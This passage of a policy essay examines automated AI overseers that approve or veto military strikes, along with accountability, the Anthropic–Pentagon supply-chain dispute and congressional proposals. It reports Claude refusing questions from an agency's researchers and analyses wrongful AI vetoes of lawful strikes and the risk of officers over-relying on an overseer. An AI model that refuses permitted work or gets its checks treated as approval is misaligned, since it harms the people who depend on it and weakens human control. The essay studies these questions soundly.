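Even if Sari is right, his argument gives little support to machine approval of planned strikes. He says that if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than a machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. If staff chose the warehouse days ago, a lawyer has time to read the file. Sari also reports near-universal agreement that current AI can't make the value judgements that proportionality requires. His case for full delegation is strongest when human checking would take so long that the military advantage would be lost.

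The second premise, that a machine can't answer for a decision, is true in the sense that no court can punish a machine. The draft text that a UN group of experts was discussing in June 2026 also rules out transferring responsibility to machines. But someone else may be able to answer for what the machine did. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that accountability follows control. He considers human control meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". He thinks people can exercise that control when they design and test a system, operate it or supervise it, without having to approve every strike.

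In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone to strike a man in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If several men in the area wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff gave it a poor description. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, its designers and testers may be at fault. If it could never tell the colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be responsible.

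Another of DiNapoli's cases suggests that accountability doesn't always follow control. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. Civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely, but DiNapoli cites reporting that nobody who developed or deployed it faced any known consequences. If an automated overseer wrongly approved a strike, the officer who relied on it might also be blamed. A rule assigning responsibility in advance for the overseer's thresholds, data and updates would make this less likely.

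The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. A surgeon may refuse to operate until a machine has tested the patient's blood, but we wouldn't say the machine authorised the operation. Similarly, a commander could need the overseer's approval and still be the person who authorises the strike. The premises rule out only an arrangement in which the machine's approval replaces a person's.

For American covert action the matter is simpler, because only the President can make the finding.

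DiNapoli has a different reason for keeping people involved. He concedes that AI may come to assess key aspects of proportionality better than people do, but he worries that it would only follow the law. He imagines an armed drone following enemy fighters through a city. It fires on a quiet street and kills several civilians, a number the law may allow. A person might have waited one more block, until the fighters reached a clearing with no civilians.

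Programmers can build in some of this restraint. Arkin's governor, for example, searched for the weapon release point that would do the least harm. But programmers have to think of each case beforehand, while a person watching the street can see a reason to wait that nobody anticipated. A machine that tests only whether an attack is lawful shouldn't have final authority to approve it.

### Does a veto need less justification?

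A machine that can only refuse strikes seems much easier to defend than one that can authorize them. A wrongly permitted strike kills people who would otherwise have lived, while a wrong refusal leaves the command where it would have been without the strike, and it can look for another way. On this view, a veto is one more restriction on the use of force and needs less justification than a permission.

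A wrongful veto can also kill people. If the overseer blocks a strike on a rocket crew to protect a farmhouse that no longer exists, the rockets may hit a town. Soldiers under fire may die if it refuses them air support.

How much this matters depends on the numbers. The AI reviewer in the earlier wartime example stopped 18 unlawful strikes a day and wrongly blocked 49 lawful ones. Suppose each unlawful strike would have killed five civilians, and that an officer who can override the reviewer would release 40 of the 49 lawful strikes and 3 of the 18 unlawful ones.

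| | Binding veto | Block with override |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful strikes stopped | 18 | 15 |
| Civilian deaths prevented | 90 | 75 |
| Lawful strikes lost | 49 | 9 |
| Lives each lost strike would have to save to cancel the benefit | 1.8 | 8.3 |

With a binding veto, the overseer does more harm than good if the lawful strikes it blocks would each have saved more than 1.8 lives on average, after subtracting any civilians they would have killed. If an officer can override the veto, that threshold rises to 8.3. This lets through three unlawful strikes, but it makes the overseer much easier to justify. The calculation leaves out any harm from the delay while the officer decides, which could be serious for soldiers under fire.

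People may also treat a strike as approved because the overseer didn't block it, even though the overseer has no power to permit anything. Suppose it checks only the place, the time and the list of protected sites, and doesn't block a strike. The officer assumes it has also checked the civilian estimate, so he doesn't read the estimate himself. The screen should list what the overseer did not check.

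*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests a stronger remedy for a similar problem in AI companies, where staff approve code they may not understand. Auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the work would stop until they could. An armed force could do the same with a sample of the strikes its overseer had let through, asking the commander why each one was lawful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation, but they haven't yet shown that their own audits have this effect.

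The safety-catch argument therefore holds only if vetoes are rare or easy to correct, and if officers keep checking the strikes that the overseer lets through.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that supplies an AI model can also refuse. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether it should be able to.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later talks, it wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, which criticises the Pentagon's decision, OpenAI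 agreed to "any lawful use" of its products.

The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from its contracts and from the work its contractors do for it. The Pentagon issued the designation in March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, one for each statute.

In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the first statute, section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. She found that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

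On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It covers interference by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

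The majority's reasoning is close to the argument that wrongful vetoes lead to deaths. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic said a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

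The evidence has weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority also found that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law required before such an order, but treated this as harmless error.

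On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is thin evidence for a forecast. The designation under the second statute was still in force on 20 November.

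The Pentagon has also cancelled Anthropic's military contracts, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays reporting by Al Jazeera. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ban "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two limits at the centre of the talks. He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also cites a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

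### Independent oversight or private control?

A supplier does well on the appointment test of institutional independence because the Pentagon can't dismiss its managers. It does fairly well on the funding test if, like Anthropic, it is willing to lose the contract. It does badly on the other tests. A company writes its own mandate in its terms of use and can change it without asking any legislature. It may not know what an agency does with its model on a classified network, and if it does, secrecy laws limit what it can publish. People whom the operation might harm cannot appeal to the company.

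A company also controls only its own product. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. A supplier's refusal can stop an operation only if no other supplier will help, and a few executives would then have real power over a government's military decisions.

Wei and Shu see that power as the main danger. They want the state to keep control over which model to use, when to update it, what it must refuse and who approves the final action. Otherwise, a supplier can influence operations by changing its rules, updating the model or threatening to withdraw it. They propose treating models as replaceable parts whose output people can always reject. They haven't tested this design, and they keep parts of it secret.

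The diagnosis is reasonable, but the state could control the rules for refusals through an outside body that answers to the legislature rather than through the operating agency.

Anthropic's refusal was therefore a restraint imposed by a private company, and a poor substitute for independent oversight. It was still useful because it made the Pentagon argue in public and in court about limits that it might otherwise have settled in a contract negotiation. A legislature is better placed than either party to decide whether those limits were right.

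The ruling could also affect automated overseers. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court was concerned with whether a supplier could limit functions that the government thinks it needs. An overseer that refuses strikes limits such a function. If the Pentagon came to dislike the refusals, it might try to exclude the contractor that supplied the overseer on the same grounds. A statute that required the overseer would make this harder.

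### Proposals that keep the last word with people

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) suggested that Congress regulate the most dangerous national security AI the way it regulates covert action. The President would have to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency could use a high-risk tool. The determination would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and conclude that the tool is lawful, is necessary for national security, and has benefits that outweigh its risks. The President would notify certain committees of Congress soon afterwards and keep them informed of significant failures and changes.

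The plan would cover tools that could start an armed conflict or use force autonomously, tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and tools whose discovery could seriously damage foreign relations. If presidential approval proved too slow, Deeks would let cabinet members sign instead.

Deeks's proposal, made in an article rather than a bill, would make a senior person accountable for the choice of tool, and it would apply to intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It would have the same gap as a finding, because one signature could cover thousands of actions.

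Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, introduced on 8 June 2026, deals more directly with individual strikes. The Pentagon would have to name an accountable commander for any engagement with an AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and that commander would keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Each autonomous weapon would have to stay within set areas, targets and times. If it couldn't, it would have to fail closed, halting the engagement until its operator and commander had reviewed it. The bill would also forbid using AI to remove people from decisions about nuclear weapons.

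A commander with "ultimate discretion" could presumably take advice from an automated overseer or override its refusal. A binding veto would be harder to reconcile with that phrase, though one could argue that the phrase protects only the decision to use force, not a right to use it. Congress would do well to settle this in the text.

The bill applies to the Pentagon and exempts cyber capabilities and certain defensive systems, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. It would therefore do little about covert hacking or influence campaigns by the CIA. In June, the bill and related ones from Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand were waiting for a Senate committee to consider them.

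The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would instead direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that helps to plan operations, develop targets, choose weapons or recommend attacks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change".

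DiNapoli gives an example of the gap it would fill. In a 2020 exercise, the US Army tested one system that compiled targeting data, another that recognised threats and produced coordinates, and a third that matched weapons to targets. Together they did much of the work that leads to a strike, but the directive didn't apply to them because none was a weapon.

The House text would cover systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. An automated overseer that could block a strike would probably fit that description, so the Pentagon would have to set rules for the overseer as well as for the systems it checks. As of June 2026, the provision was only in the committee's version, and both chambers still had to agree on a final bill.
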